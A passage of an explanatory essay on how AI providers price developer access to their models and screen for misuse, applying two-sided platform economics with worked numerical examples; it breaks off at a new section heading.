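# Cheap developer access to frontier AI models: two-sided pricing, ecosystem growth and the screening of misuse

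## How do AI companies sell access to their models, and how do they screen for misuse?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. The strongest models need expensive specialised chips, so most customers buy access from a provider, a company that trains or hosts models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Providers sell access in two main ways. Members of the public can use the provider's own chat application, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Developers, the people and firms that build software, can connect their software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the model and returns its answers. The people who use the finished product are end users, whether the product belongs to the provider or to a developer.

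AI companies offer much of the access to their models cheaply, and some of it for free. They also try to keep out people who would use the models for attacks or scams, or who would take more than the terms allow. Screening can conflict with making access easy, because people can often abuse a product more readily when it is easy to try.

### From sign-up to a live application

Suppose a three-person firm wants to sell letting agents a tool for answering tenants' letters, and chooses OpenAI. One founder opens an account and creates an API key, the starting point in OpenAI's *Developer quickstart*. The key is a secret string that the firm's software attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell whose request it is. Before issuing a first key, OpenAI sends a code to the customer's phone. It no longer does this for people who only want ChatGPT, according to its page *What does phone verification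 look like?*. New API accounts pay in advance, with a minimum purchase of $5, and OpenAI deducts from the balance as the software runs, according to *What is prepaid billing?*.

AI companies bill by the token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Suppose a tenant's letter and the firm's instructions to the model total 1,500 words, or 2,000 tokens, and the drafted reply is 300 words, or 400 tokens. At made-up prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each letter costs 0.4 cents for input and 0.4 cents for output, so ten thousand letters a month cost $80. Many models also write out reasoning that isn't shown in the answer, and these hidden tokens are billed as output too. If the model uses 1,600 tokens for reasoning on each letter, the cost per letter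 triples to 2.4 cents and the monthly bill rises to $240.

The firm also has to stay within rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens it may use in a minute or a day. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Rate limits* allowed a customer who had bought $5 of use 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute on most of the main models, with total use capped at $500 a month. Whichever cap the firm reaches first limits its use. If all 4,000 tokens of a letter count, the firm runs out of tokens at 250 letters a minute, far short of 5,000 requests. The caps rise automatically with spending, and a customer whose purchases total $500 may use up to $200,000 a month.

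Once the tool is live, letting agents log in to a website that carries the firm's name, and they may never learn which model drafts their letters. OpenAI receives their requests under the firm's key and cannot readily tell one agent from another unless the firm labels them. Without those labels, OpenAI may not know which agent is responsible if someone misuses the tool.

### Ways to pay, and ways not to

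The firm in the example pays the list price per token. There are several ways to pay less.

A free tier gives developers ongoing use of a model at no charge, usually up to a limit per minute or per day. Google's free tier for the Gemini API requires only an active project on its cloud service. The first paid tier requires a linked billing account, and the highest requires $1,000 of past spending and 30 days since the first successful payment. Credits are grants of free use, typically a one-off sum for a start-up, a student or a researcher. OpenAI and Anthropic also use the word for balances that customers buy, but here it means only the grants.

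A flat-rate subscription charges a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Most of Anthropic's paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. A subscriber who reaches a limit can continue at standard API rates. Below the limit, another request costs Anthropic money but costs the subscriber nothing extra. Developers use subscriptions as well as end users. The Max plan, for instance, includes Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Developers can also use a subscription, within its limits, to run Anthropic's kit for building software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Since 7 October 2026 the Max, Ultra and Team plans have also included monthly API credits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Because subscriptions serve both groups, it is hard to say how much of the price pays for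 an end user's access and how much for a developer's.

Finally, there is the provider's own free chat application. Here the provider deals with the end user directly, and no developer stands between them.

### Why a free request differs from a free download

Marginal cost is what a provider spends to serve one more request or customer. It is close to zero for ordinary software such as a word processor, because another copy costs almost nothing to send and runs on the customer's own machine. It is higher for a language model on a provider's servers, because each request occupies the provider's chips while the model reads the input and writes the answer. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, says in its documentation that it charges by the token because tokens are the main measure of computation in AI.

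The pricing of repeated text fits this account, since less fresh computation goes with a lower charge. A developer who sends the same long instructions with every request can have the provider store them in processed form. Anthropic's *Rate limits* notes that rereading stored text costs a fraction of the usual input price and by default does not count against the cap on input tokens. This evidence is indirect, because a price list shows what customers pay, not what the provider spends. A low price may still exceed marginal cost, particularly for a small model, so "cheap" and "below cost" should be treated separately. Below-cost pricing, or subsidy, means charging a group less than the marginal cost of serving it. A free request is the clear case, because the provider still bears the cost of serving it.

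The cost of serving an extra request varies by the hour, depending on how busy the provider's chips are. The request costs little beyond electricity when chips would otherwise be idle, but when they are all busy, it slows down a paying customer or pushes the provider to obtain more chips. Rate limits limit these effects, and OpenAI says its reasons for having them include managing server load, keeping access fair and protecting against abuse.

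They contain it per customer, though, and a provider counts customers by counting accounts. Suppose a free allowance costs the provider 50 cents a month when fully used. Ten thousand newcomers cost at most $5,000 a month, which may be a reasonable price for finding future customers. If one person opens all ten thousand accounts, the provider spends the same $5,000 to find a single customer who is probably a bad one.

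### Screening before, during and after use

Misuse screening covers all the checks a provider makes on who gets access and what they do with it.

Companies make some checks before granting access, including the phone code, the payment card and the customer's location. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Stricter checks require proof of identity. OpenAI introduced these for organisations in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). A person must show a physical government-issued document, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. A customer who fails keeps its existing access, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, so the check restricts only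 particular models and features. Anthropic asks for similar documents in "a few use cases", according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An ordinary new customer of either company may therefore never have to show an identity document.

During use, the main tools are rate limits and classifiers, which are automatic systems that sort requests by apparent risk. Anthropic may give new organisations lower limits than the standard ones, partly to prevent fraud, and raises them as an account builds a history. Its classifiers are versions of Claude. When one detects a possible attempt to write spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the classifiers must process trillions of tokens without using too much computing power or blocking harmless work.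 Screening therefore adds to the marginal cost of every request it covers, including free ones.

OpenAI applies similar checks specifically to biology and cybersecurity. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a further check may delay or block an answer. If a developer's organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5, OpenAI first warns it. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

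If one of the invented firm's anonymous letting agents asks for malware, OpenAI sees a malware request from the firm. Developers can attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing a name, so that OpenAI can block only that agent. OpenAI tells developers that without these identifiers, suspicious cybersecurity activity can cause the whole organisation to lose access temporarily. OpenAI recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and Anthropic also lets developers decide whether to pass on user IDs. Both companies therefore rely on developers to build part of the screening. Developers must also stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

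Anthropic's staff and software also review accounts after the fact for patterns that no single request would reveal, and the company can then warn the user or close the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about sixteen times the 690,000 reported for the same months of 2025. These figures don't show how much abuse grew, because Anthropic does not break them down by reason or separate chat accounts from API accounts. The later edition also lists breaches of the terms of service and of the regional rules as grounds for action, while the earlier one listed only breaches of the usage policy. Better detection would also raise the count, as would a few determined people who open a new account after every ban.

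The appeals are no easier to interpret. Users filed 398,000 of them in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, which is roughly one appeal in ten and under 0.4% of all bans. The true share of mistaken bans could be well above or below either figure, because someone with a thousand throwaway accounts has little reason to appeal and an innocent user may give up.

### Three kinds of misuse

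Price does not affect all abusers alike, so it helps to separate three things that providers often discuss together.

Harmful use means using a model to hurt third parties, for example through cyberattacks or scams. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw. The Google group has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, though it does not believe the model was Google's own. Attackers like these probably expect to make far more than they spend on tokens, so a higher price would do little to deter them. Payment checks might matter more, because a card or an invoice can be traced to a person.

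Account fraudsters obtain model use by deception or theft, often to resell it, and profit when cheating costs them less than legitimate access would. Free trials are an obvious target. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that fraudsters automatically register accounts in bulk, replacing old accounts with new ones, and that trial abuse helps pay for other operations. A more generous free allowance makes each fake account worth more. Scrapping the allowance would remove that incentive, but it would not stop anyone from stealing a paying customer's API key.

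The third kind is illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Providers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation is illicit when the provider's terms forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate developer could exceed in a day. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their pattern across accounts.

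Because distillers need so many answers, the price per token matters more to them than to someone planning a single attack. But Anthropic's rule on China barred these companies from openly buying commercial access at any price, and distilling is far cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. They got access through resellers who run networks of fake accounts, so distillation on this scale depended on account fraud. Anthropic says fraudsters most often set up such accounts by exploiting its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Providers often give credits to the groups these programmes serve, but Anthropic does not say whether free use or lighter checks attracted the fraudsters.

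Two-sided platforms serve two groups and may charge one of them very little because its presence attracts the other. Two questions remain. The first is whether the economics of such platforms predicts which customers of AI providers get cheap access. The second is whether a provider can lower the price without weakening the screening described here.

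## When does it pay a platform to charge one group less than cost?

Video game console makers serve both the people who play games and the companies that write them. They have typically sold the console cheaply, as a loss leader, and made their money from game developers, who pay a royalty on each copy of a game and a fixed fee for the development kit. Makers of personal computer operating systems do the reverse. They make their money from users and attract software developers with cheap tools and support.

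In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2003) examine why platforms favour one group over another. They list fifteen kinds of business in which one group appears to pay for another, and the favoured group varies from case to case. Credit card networks favour cardholders and earn from merchants, while online debit card networks do the reverse. Being a buyer or a developer is therefore evidently not enough to get the low price.

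### How Rochet and Tirole split the price

Their basic model has one platform without rivals, and a payment card network is the best fit. A transaction takes place when a buyer pays a seller by card. For each transaction the platform charges the buyer p_B and the seller p_S, and handling it costs the platform c. Buyers differ in how much they gain from using a card instead of cash, and D_B(p_B) is the number whose gain is at least p_B. D_S(p_S) is the same for sellers. Any buyer may meet any seller, so the number of transactions is the product of the two, and the platform earns

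profit = (p_B + p_S − c) × D_B(p_B) × D_S(p_S).

Now suppose the platform raises the buyer's price by one cent. It earns one cent more on every transaction that still happens, but it loses some transactions. How many depends on the buyers' price elasticity e_B, the percentage by which their demand falls when the price rises by one percent. One cent is a fraction 1/p_B of the price, so the platform loses a fraction e_B/p_B of its transactions. Each lost transaction costs it the whole margin, p_B + p_S − c. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, which means that the margin times e_B/p_B equals one, or that the margin equals p_B/e_B. The same reasoning applies to sellers, and the margin is the same too, because the platform loses the whole transaction whichever party walks away. Hence the rule:

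p_B + p_S − c = p_B/e_B = p_S/e_S.

The rule also determines the total price. Each price equals its group's elasticity times the margin, so the margin is 1/(e_B + e_S) of the total. An ordinary monopolist's margin follows the same formula with a single elasticity. The new part is how the total is split between the two groups, with their prices in the same ratio as their elasticities.

This rule seems backwards because it appears to set a higher price for the group that is more sensitive to price. In an invented example, ten buyers gain between 0 and 10 cents from using a card, evenly spread, and six sellers gain between 0 and 6 cents. Each transaction costs the platform 4 cents. The best prices are 6 cents for buyers and 2 cents for sellers. Four buyers and four sellers then take part, which makes 16 transactions with a margin of 4 cents each. Charging buyers one cent more would raise their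 price by a sixth and drive away a quarter of them, so their elasticity is 6/4, or 1.5. For sellers it is 2/4, or 0.5. Dividing each group's price by its elasticity gives 4 cents, as the rule requires.

Sellers pay less here because they gain less from cards, and their elasticity is low because their price is low. The elasticities would be different if the platform chose different prices. An ordinary monopolist facing an elasticity of 0.5 would raise its price, because that would bring in more revenue. The card network does not, because it would also lose the buyers' 6 cents with every seller it drove away.

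The split matters even if the total stays at 8 cents. Charging buyers 5 cents and sellers 3 gives five buyers and three sellers, so 15 transactions instead of 16. Moving a cent the other way from the original split also gives 15. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) later defined a two-sided market as one where the number of transactions depends on the split. This definition excludes cases where the two groups can pass the charges on to each other.

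We can't tell from the model whether the card network charges sellers less than they cost, because the 4 cents is the cost of a transaction, which needs both a buyer and a seller. If the platform's accountants assign half the cost to each party, sellers exactly cover their share. If they assign all of it to sellers, sellers pay half of what they cost, and if they assign all of it to buyers, everything sellers pay is profit. Rochet and Tirole warn that people who speak of profit centres and loss leaders often allocate the costs arbitrarily. Their rule can explain why one group pays less than another, but showing that a group pays less than it costs requires a model in which each group has its own cost.

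### Giving each group its own cost

Mark Armstrong modelled what determines which group, if either, gets a subsidy in an early version of *Competition in two-sided markets* (Armstrong 2002), published in final form in 2006. In his model, people pay to join the platform, not for each transaction, and serving a member of either group has a separate cost. A game console fits this model because the maker has to build one for each player, whether or not that player ever buys a game.

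For a platform without rivals, Armstrong's rule for the price to one group, say developers, is:

price to developers = cost of serving a developer − benefit that one more developer brings to end users + market-power term.

Economists call the benefit in the middle a cross-side effect. It matters to the platform because end users will pay more to join when there are more developers. The market-power term arises because the platform usually has to lower the price for all developers to attract one more, and so gives up revenue from those who would have joined anyway. Below-cost pricing pays when the cross-side effect is larger than the market-power term.

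The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real company. Count developers (n_D) and end users (n_U) in thousands, and let each pay a monthly fee, p_D or p_U, in dollars:

n_D = 6 + 0.2 n_U − p_D

n_U = 12 + n_D − p_U

Suppose a thousand more developers are worth $1 a month to each end user, while a thousand more end users are worth only 20 cents a month to each developer. Serving a developer costs $4 a month and serving an end user costs $2. The platform makes the most profit by charging developers $1.50 and end users $9.50. It loses $2.50 on each of its 6,250 developers, or $15,625, and makes $7.50 on each of its 8,750 end users, or $65,625, for a monthly profit of $50,000.

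The right price for developers is $1.50 because, at that price, adding one more developer while the number of end users stays fixed gains the platform as much as it costs. The new developer pays $1.50 and costs $4 to serve. She makes the platform a tenth of a cent more valuable to each of 8,750 end users, so the platform can raise their fees by $8.75 in total. To attract her, it has to lower the fee by a tenth of a cent for 6,250 developers, which costs $6.25. The gains and the costs both total $10.25. Armstrong's rule therefore gives a developer price of 4 − 8.75 + 6.25 = 1.5. For end users, the same calculation gives 2 − 1.25 + 8.75 = 9.5, because they bring developers only a small benefit.

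Suppose a regulator, or the platform's own board, forbids charging developers less than the $4 they cost. The platform then charges them exactly $4 and lowers the end users' fee to $8. It keeps 3,500 developers and 7,500 end users, and its profit falls to $45,000. So the subsidy costs $15,625 and raises earnings from end users by $20,625. The net gain of $5,000 is only a tenth of the profit with the subsidy, and the platform would need to know its customers fairly well to be sure of it.

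End users also do better with the subsidy. Each pays $1.50 more but gains $2.75 from the 2,750 extra developers. The platform in this example charges developers less than cost even though it has no rivals, so a below-cost price need not mean that a firm is trying to ruin its rivals, though competition authorities sometimes treat it as a sign of that. *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms* (Peitz, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that when two groups benefit each other, even the fees that would be best for society as a whole are below marginal cost.

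Separating costs by group doesn't always settle what "below cost" means. Weyl's *Monopolies in Two-Sided Markets* (2008) extends Armstrong's model by adding a cost for each interaction between the groups to the cost of serving each member. Like the card network's 4 cents, the interaction cost can't be meaningfully divided between the groups. A subsidy is therefore easiest to identify when most of the cost comes from serving one group.

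### Giving the product away

A platform might even profit from charging developers nothing. *Two-Sided Network Effects* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2005) examines free software and other information products, such as document readers and web browsers that companies gave away while charging for the programs that create documents or run websites. It shows that a firm can rationally invest in a product to give away forever, even without competitors, if the free product raises demand enough for the one it sells. Either group can be the one that gets the free product, and the giveaway can make customers better off while raising the firm's profit.

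The result is strongest where an extra copy costs almost nothing. Suppose that serving a developer in the example costs nothing instead of $4. The platform would then make the most profit, $81,250, by paying each developer $1.25 a month to join. If it can't pay people to join, it can let developers in for free and earn nearly as much, $80,000.

With the original cost of $4, free access for developers is a small mistake. The platform would attract 7,900 developers and 9,500 end users, charge end users $10.40 and earn $48,200. That is $1,800 less than it would earn at the best price, but $3,200 more than it would earn by charging developers the cost of serving them. The numbers are made up, but profit usually changes slowly near the best price, so a firm that finds a price of zero simpler to run or advertise may lose little profit by choosing it. The loss grows with the cost of serving each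 free customer, which is higher for a language model than for a word processor.

A firm may offer a free version even when it serves only one group of users. Many firms give away a basic version and charge for a better one, a practice known as freemium. Belleflamme and Peitz (2020), in *Network goods, price discrimination, and two-sided platforms*, derive this practice from a model in which a single firm sells one product to people who value it differently and benefit from each other's use of it. The free users make the product more valuable to the paying ones, but both use the same product and sort themselves by choosing a version.

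### What can reverse the subsidy

Small changes to the example are enough to remove the developers' subsidy or to hand it to end users.

| Change to the example | Developers pay (cost $4) | End users pay (cost $2) | Who pays less than cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.50 | $9.50 | Developers |
| Developers gain $1 from a thousand more end users; end users gain 20 cents from a thousand more developers | $8.50 | $4.50 | Nobody |
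| Advertisers take the developers' place: each gains $1.60 from a thousand more end users, who lose 40 cents from a thousand more advertisers | $13.75 | $0.75 | End users |
| A $1 rise in their fee drives away half as many developers | $5.46 | $8.49 | Nobody |
| End users cannot see what developers pay | $5.60 | $7.64 | Nobody |

The second and third rows change only who benefits from whom. In each of the first three rows, the two cross-side effects add up to $1.20, and the platform has the same 6,250 developers (or advertisers), the same 8,750 end users and the same profit of $50,000. Weyl points out that in Armstrong's model generally, the sum of the two effects determines how many people join and the balance between them determines who pays. A large network with enthusiastic members on both sides could therefore have any of these three price lists. Predicting a subsidy for developers requires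 knowing that end users value additional developers a good deal more than developers value additional end users.

A platform with advertisers resembles a newspaper or a free television channel. Peitz gives such media as a typical case for below-cost pricing, because advertisers want an audience, but the audience would mostly rather do without the advertisements.

In the fourth row, developers are less sensitive to price. Attracting one more takes a fee cut twice as large, so the market-power term rises to almost $10 and outweighs the benefit to end users. A platform gains little by subsidizing developers who would have come anyway, however much end users value them. This agrees with Rochet and Tirole's rule once the elasticities are read correctly, because in both models the platform compares how many people it would lose by raising each group's price by a cent.

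The result in the last row depends on end users seeing what the platform charges developers. The subsidy is profitable because end users see that developers are getting a good deal, expect many of them to join, and agree to a higher fee. In practice, end users may not know what a platform charges developers. Suppose they instead form an expectation of how many developers will join, and that expectation turns out to be right. The platform is then tempted to charge developers more than end users expected, since no end user will notice in time. End users foresee this and expect few developers, so the platform ends up with about 1,600 developers and a profit of about $36,000, less than it would earn if someone forced it to charge developers exactly $4. Peitz describes this as a case of the opportunism problem and adds that a platform may spend money to tell one group what it charges the other.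 The problem should be milder where people can look through the available applications before they pay.

The platform must also be free to set the fees it wants. A law against below-cost prices would prevent the subsidy, and practical obstacles to paying people to join can prevent it too.

### Newcomers and rivals

In the example so far, everyone has joined expecting, correctly, that the others would join too. A new platform can't count on that. Developers may stay away because there are no end users, and end users because there are no developers. A firm can break the deadlock by making one group an offer so good that its members join whatever the others do. The second group then sees that the first has joined and will pay to reach it. Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. According to Peitz, a platform without rivals tends to subsidise the group that brings the other the larger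 benefit, regardless of which group is larger. Charging only when a transaction happens can partly replace the subsidy, because newcomers who find nobody to deal with pay nothing.

In *Chicken & Egg* (2003), Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien studied the same tactic between competing matchmakers, such as dating agencies. In a simplified case that ignores the platforms' costs, ten developers and ten end users all belong to an established platform. Each gains $1 from every member of the other group, or $10 in total, and pays a $6 fee, which leaves $4. A newcomer that wants the developers has to assume they expect no end users to follow, so it must pay each developer slightly more than $4 to switch. Once the developers have left, the old platform is worthless to end users, so the newcomer can charge them almost $10 each and collect about $100, after spending about $40 on the developers.

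The established platform can defend itself only by leaving its members better off. If it charges everyone $1, the newcomer has to pay developers slightly more than $9 each and still makes a profit of almost $10. The attack stops being profitable only when the fees fall to zero. This matches the result that Peitz reports for two platforms that compete purely on price, in which everybody ends up on one platform and that platform may make no profit. In such a market, a subsidy to one group is an expense of staying in business, not evidence that the platform is earning well from the other group.

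The outcome changes if people can join more than one platform. The newcomer then only needs to pay developers a little, because they give up nothing by joining. But it can't charge end users $10, because the old platform still has all its developers and costs $6. Rochet and Tirole report that Caillaud and Jullien found competition to be more intense when platforms cannot stop people from joining several.

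Armstrong studied the common case in which members of one group join a single platform and members of the other join several. Suppose each reader takes one newspaper and advertisers buy space in many. An advertiser can reach a given reader only through her newspaper, so the newspapers do not compete for advertisers and each can charge them a monopoly price. They do compete for readers, and they compete harder because every reader brings in advertising revenue. Suppose a reader costs $2 to serve and brings in $1.50 from advertisers, and competition would normally allow a markup of $1. The newspaper then charges her $1.50 ($2 plus $1 minus $1.50), which is less than the cost of serving her. Armstrong called this situation a competitive bottleneck. It fits consoles rather well, if most players own one console and developers write for several.

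Personal computers fit poorly with the theory that platforms charge the group that joins several of them and subsidize the group that joins only one. Many developers write for more than one operating system and most people use only one, yet developers get the cheap access. One explanation is that a monopoly price can be low. The platform in the main example faces no competition for developers, but it charges them only $1.50 because end users value additional developers so much. Peitz also reports a later result that the group joining a single platform does not always pay less than it would if both groups joined only one. Who gets the subsidy therefore depends on the size of the cross-side effects as well as on who joins several platforms.

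Low prices can also steer people away from a rival. When Visa lowers its charge to merchants, some become more willing to refuse American Express, if enough American Express customers also carry a Visa card. Platforms that do not charge by the transaction can steer people by putting more effort into serving them. In an example from Rochet and Tirole, a software platform that offers better development kits, support and programming interfaces encourages developers to tailor applications to it and probably to spend less time on its competitors. A platform may therefore try to attract developers mainly because they could otherwise build for a rival, even when each of them brings end users only a modest benefit.

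Platforms commonly charge one group less than cost, and some even pay that group to take part, according to a chapter Evans wrote with Richard Schmalensee in *Platform Economics* (Evans 2011). Their example is a singles nightclub, which may offer women a lower entry price or free drinks when too few of them come. It may also use methods other than price, such as picking women out of the queue at the door. In a comment to the US Department of Justice, Evans describes platforms that charge one group just enough to cover the cost of serving it, so the price is low but not subsidized.

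Observers cannot tell from a single year's prices whether a platform is offering a lasting subsidy or an introductory discount. White and Weyl describe a tendency among software and media platforms to charge little while they have few members and more once the service has matured. The models of Rochet and Tirole and of Armstrong have no launch period, and White and Weyl regard them as shorthand for this pricing over time. If developers get a low price because the platform is new, the price should rise once enough end users have joined. If they get it because each additional developer is still worth more to end users than the market-power term, the price can stay below cost for as long as that remains true.

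## Is a model API a two-sided platform?

The price rules of Rochet and Tirole and of Armstrong apply to a business that sets a separate price for each of two groups. An API provider bills only developers. The letting agents who use the invented firm's letter-answering tool pay the firm, not OpenAI. Platform economics can explain cheap access only if an API is a two-sided platform, and economists disagree about how to tell whether it is one.

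### When the split of the price does not matter

Rochet and Tirole compare a platform's charges with value-added tax. It makes no difference whether the shop or the customer pays the tax to the government, because the shop adjusts its price to compensate. If a platform's charges work the same way, only their total matters and the market is one-sided.

Suppose the agents receive 20,000 letters a month, and the value to them of a drafted reply is spread evenly between 0 and 20 cents. The provider charges 2 cents in tokens for each reply, and the developer has no other costs and no competitors. If the provider billed the agents directly, the developer would earn most by charging them 9 cents, so they would pay 11 cents a reply in total and buy 9,000 replies. If the provider bills the developer instead, she raises her price to 11 cents. The agents still pay 11 cents and buy 9,000 replies, the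 developer still keeps 9 cents on each, or $810 a month, and the provider still collects $180. Because the developer passes the fee on in full, nobody is better or worse off.

The total does matter. If the provider stops charging for tokens, the developer cuts her price by only one cent, to 10 cents, and sells 10,000 replies. Cheaper tokens bring more use, but a cheaper input does the same in any industry, as when a baker pays less for flour and sells more bread.

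Several things can stop a developer from passing the fee on. Rochet and Tirole give the example of a website that pays for its outgoing traffic. Each visitor would owe so little that collecting the payment might cost more than the payment itself, so a site that publishes for free might publish less instead. A free AI application is in the same position. A developer who charges a flat monthly price can recover her average token bill, but a user who pays nothing for each extra reply will probably ask for more replies than one who pays 2 cents. Platforms also sometimes forbid passing charges on, as card networks do when they require shops to charge the same price for cash and cards.

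Developers also use tokens to build and test a tool before it has any customers. Once the tool is on sale, that cost no longer affects its most profitable price, but it can discourage a developer from building the tool at all. Free allowances and start-up credits often cover this stage, so the split of the price is more likely to matter there than in the monthly bill of a busy application.

Even then, the provider needs to recover its costs. Suppose each reply costs the provider exactly the 2 cents. If it gives the tokens away, it loses $200 a month on 10,000 replies. The developer's profit rises by $190, and the agents gain $95 from the lower price and the extra replies. Together they gain $285, which is more than the provider loses. For this reason, Rochet and Tirole find that a platform often does best to charge less than cost for each transaction, which offsets the sellers' mark-up, and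 to recover the money through fixed fees on both groups. A fixed fee on the developer alone could recover at most $190 of the $200, so the provider would have to charge the agents as well.

### Platform, input supplier or reseller

Hagiu and Wright (2015), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, object that Rochet and Tirole's test counts too many businesses as platforms. A supermarket that paid its suppliers more and charged shoppers more would probably sell a different amount, but most economists would not call it a platform. Their own definition requires the two groups to deal with each other directly, meaning that they, rather than the firm in the middle, control the main terms, such as price and quality. Both groups must also be affiliated with the platform, meaning that each has made an investment specific to it, such as buying a console or learning to write iPhone applications.

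Windows meets both requirements because people install it and software developers write for it. Intel's processors are just as necessary to run the software, but developers typically make few choices specific to the processor. Hagiu and Wright therefore classify Intel as an input supplier.

A plain API is closer to Intel, although with the API the unaffiliated group is the end users. The developer writes instructions for a particular model and tests her product on it, while the letting agent signs up only with the developer. A label naming the model would not make the agent affiliated with the provider, since Hagiu and Wright do not count the "Intel Inside" campaign as affiliation. Another good application may well benefit letting agents, but the provider cannot charge them more for it and earns only from the tokens the application uses. In their newsletter, *Platform Chronicles*, Hagiu and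 Wright asked in 2022 when API businesses have real network effects and when they are "just one-sided outsourcing services".

An input supplier can try to become a platform. Hagiu and Wright contrast McDonald's, which had no loyalty scheme covering its American franchisees, with Subway, whose loyalty card tied customers to the chain because it worked across franchises. An AI provider could similarly have people sign in to developers' products with the provider's own account. It would then have to attract both developers and their users, which is expensive, and Hagiu and Wright note that some firms are better off remaining suppliers.

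Applications inside a chat assistant come closest to a two-sided platform, because the end user has an account with the provider and the developer builds something that works only there. In January 2024, OpenAI opened its GPT Store, where ChatGPT users can find versions of the assistant made by other people. Hagiu and Wright (2025), in *Could the GPT Store Turn ChatGPT into a Platform Powerhouse?*, see potential for cross-side effects like those between iPhone users and application developers. But they regard ChatGPT's existing network effects as weak, and according to the abstract, OpenAI would have to turn the store into a full marketplace for AI applications.

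Connectors, which let an assistant reach an outside service such as a calendar or a shop's catalogue, are harder to classify. If the end user picks the shop and the shop sets its own terms, they deal with each other directly. If the assistant picks the shop and decides how to present the offer, the provider controls part of the sale and acts more like a retailer.

Hagiu and Wright (2011), in an earlier version of *Multi-Sided Platforms*, describe a continuum between platforms and other firms, and they allow one part of a firm to be a platform when the rest is not. They also suggest asking how much value would be lost without direct dealings between the sides. ChatGPT would still answer questions and draft letters without outside applications, so by that standard it is mainly a product with a small platform attached.

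Some services offer models from many companies. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a question-and-answer article on the economist Alex Smolin's research, describes Quora's Poe and GitHub Copilot as resellers. Subscribers to either get a monthly budget to spend on different models, and Copilot also lets them exceed it at a fixed price per request. A service that sent each request to a suitable model and let every model's owner set its own price would be closer to a marketplace, with the companies that supply models on one side and the people who use them on the other. A low price to users might then be a subsidy from the marketplace, even if every model's owner charged the marketplace full price.

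Such a service might have good reason to start as a reseller. A new marketplace has to attract buyers and sellers at once, but a reseller can buy the goods itself. Hagiu and Wright point out that Amazon attracted buyers by selling books and only later opened its site to other sellers.

Competition between providers and developers is a further difficulty with treating a provider as a platform. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, the big AI companies are moving into applications and so beginning to compete with the developers who buy from them. Each major provider also has a policy that lets it disconnect a competing developer. A good game brings players to the console it was written for, but a provider with its own programming assistant may lose end users to a better one built on its API. The provider still sells the tokens, but it has less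 reason to subsidise that developer than the platform models suggest.

### Discounts within one group

A provider may have reasons to sell cheaply that are unrelated to a second group. One is that its customers differ in how much they would pay, and it cannot tell them apart. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025, revised March 2026) studies a seller that offers a menu of token budgets to users who value many different tasks. Under the paper's assumptions about how tokens produce useful answers, a single number summarises each user's demand, so the seller can let users sort themselves by choosing a budget. In the most profitable arrangement, buyers commit to a certain sum and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost.

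A simpler invented case shows the sorting. A student values one million tokens at $10 and wants no more. A programmer values one million at $15 and ten million at $60. Each million costs the provider $2. The provider can sell the small budget for $10 and the large one for $55. It can't charge the programmer the full $60, because she would then buy the small budget, which is worth $5 more to her than its price. The heavier user therefore gets a discount, paying $5.50 per million while the student pays $10.

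Neither of them pays less than cost, and the same is true of such menus in general. If a plan loses money, the provider can withdraw it. Its buyers then move to a profitable plan or leave, and either is better for the provider than the loss. A menu can therefore explain a low price per token for heavy users, but it can't explain a free tier unless the provider benefits from that tier's users in some other way. In theory, heavy users don't always get better terms. An earlier paper, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025), found that the seller could use plans that combine a fixed fee with a price per token, with higher mark-ups for more intensive users.

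API customers mostly pay a single price per token, with no subscription fee or volume discount, according to an article from the Toulouse School of Economics. The article interprets this as a strategy of putting growth ahead of short-term profit, and cites a roughly 90% fall in the price of GPT-4-level capability over 16 months. This evidence is weak, because a single price per token can include any mark-up, and prices also fall when costs do.

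Freemium is a more natural explanation of free access. Suppose a developer on the free tier costs the provider 50 cents a month and stays for six months before leaving or starting to pay, for a total of $3. If 4% of free developers become paying customers and each eventually brings in $100 of profit, the provider earns $4 for every $3 it spends.

In this calculation, the provider gives a group of developers a discount and recovers it from the same group later, so end users are not involved. Rochet and Tirole draw a similar contrast with razors and blades. Someone who buys a razor takes into account the blades he will need, so the manufacturer can shift its profit from one to the other. But a developer deciding whether to join a two-sided platform ignores the benefit her application would bring to end users, and the platform lowers her price to make up for this. Freemium would be profitable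 even if the developers' applications brought the provider no new end users, as long as enough developers later bought tokens.

### Low prices now, loyal developers later

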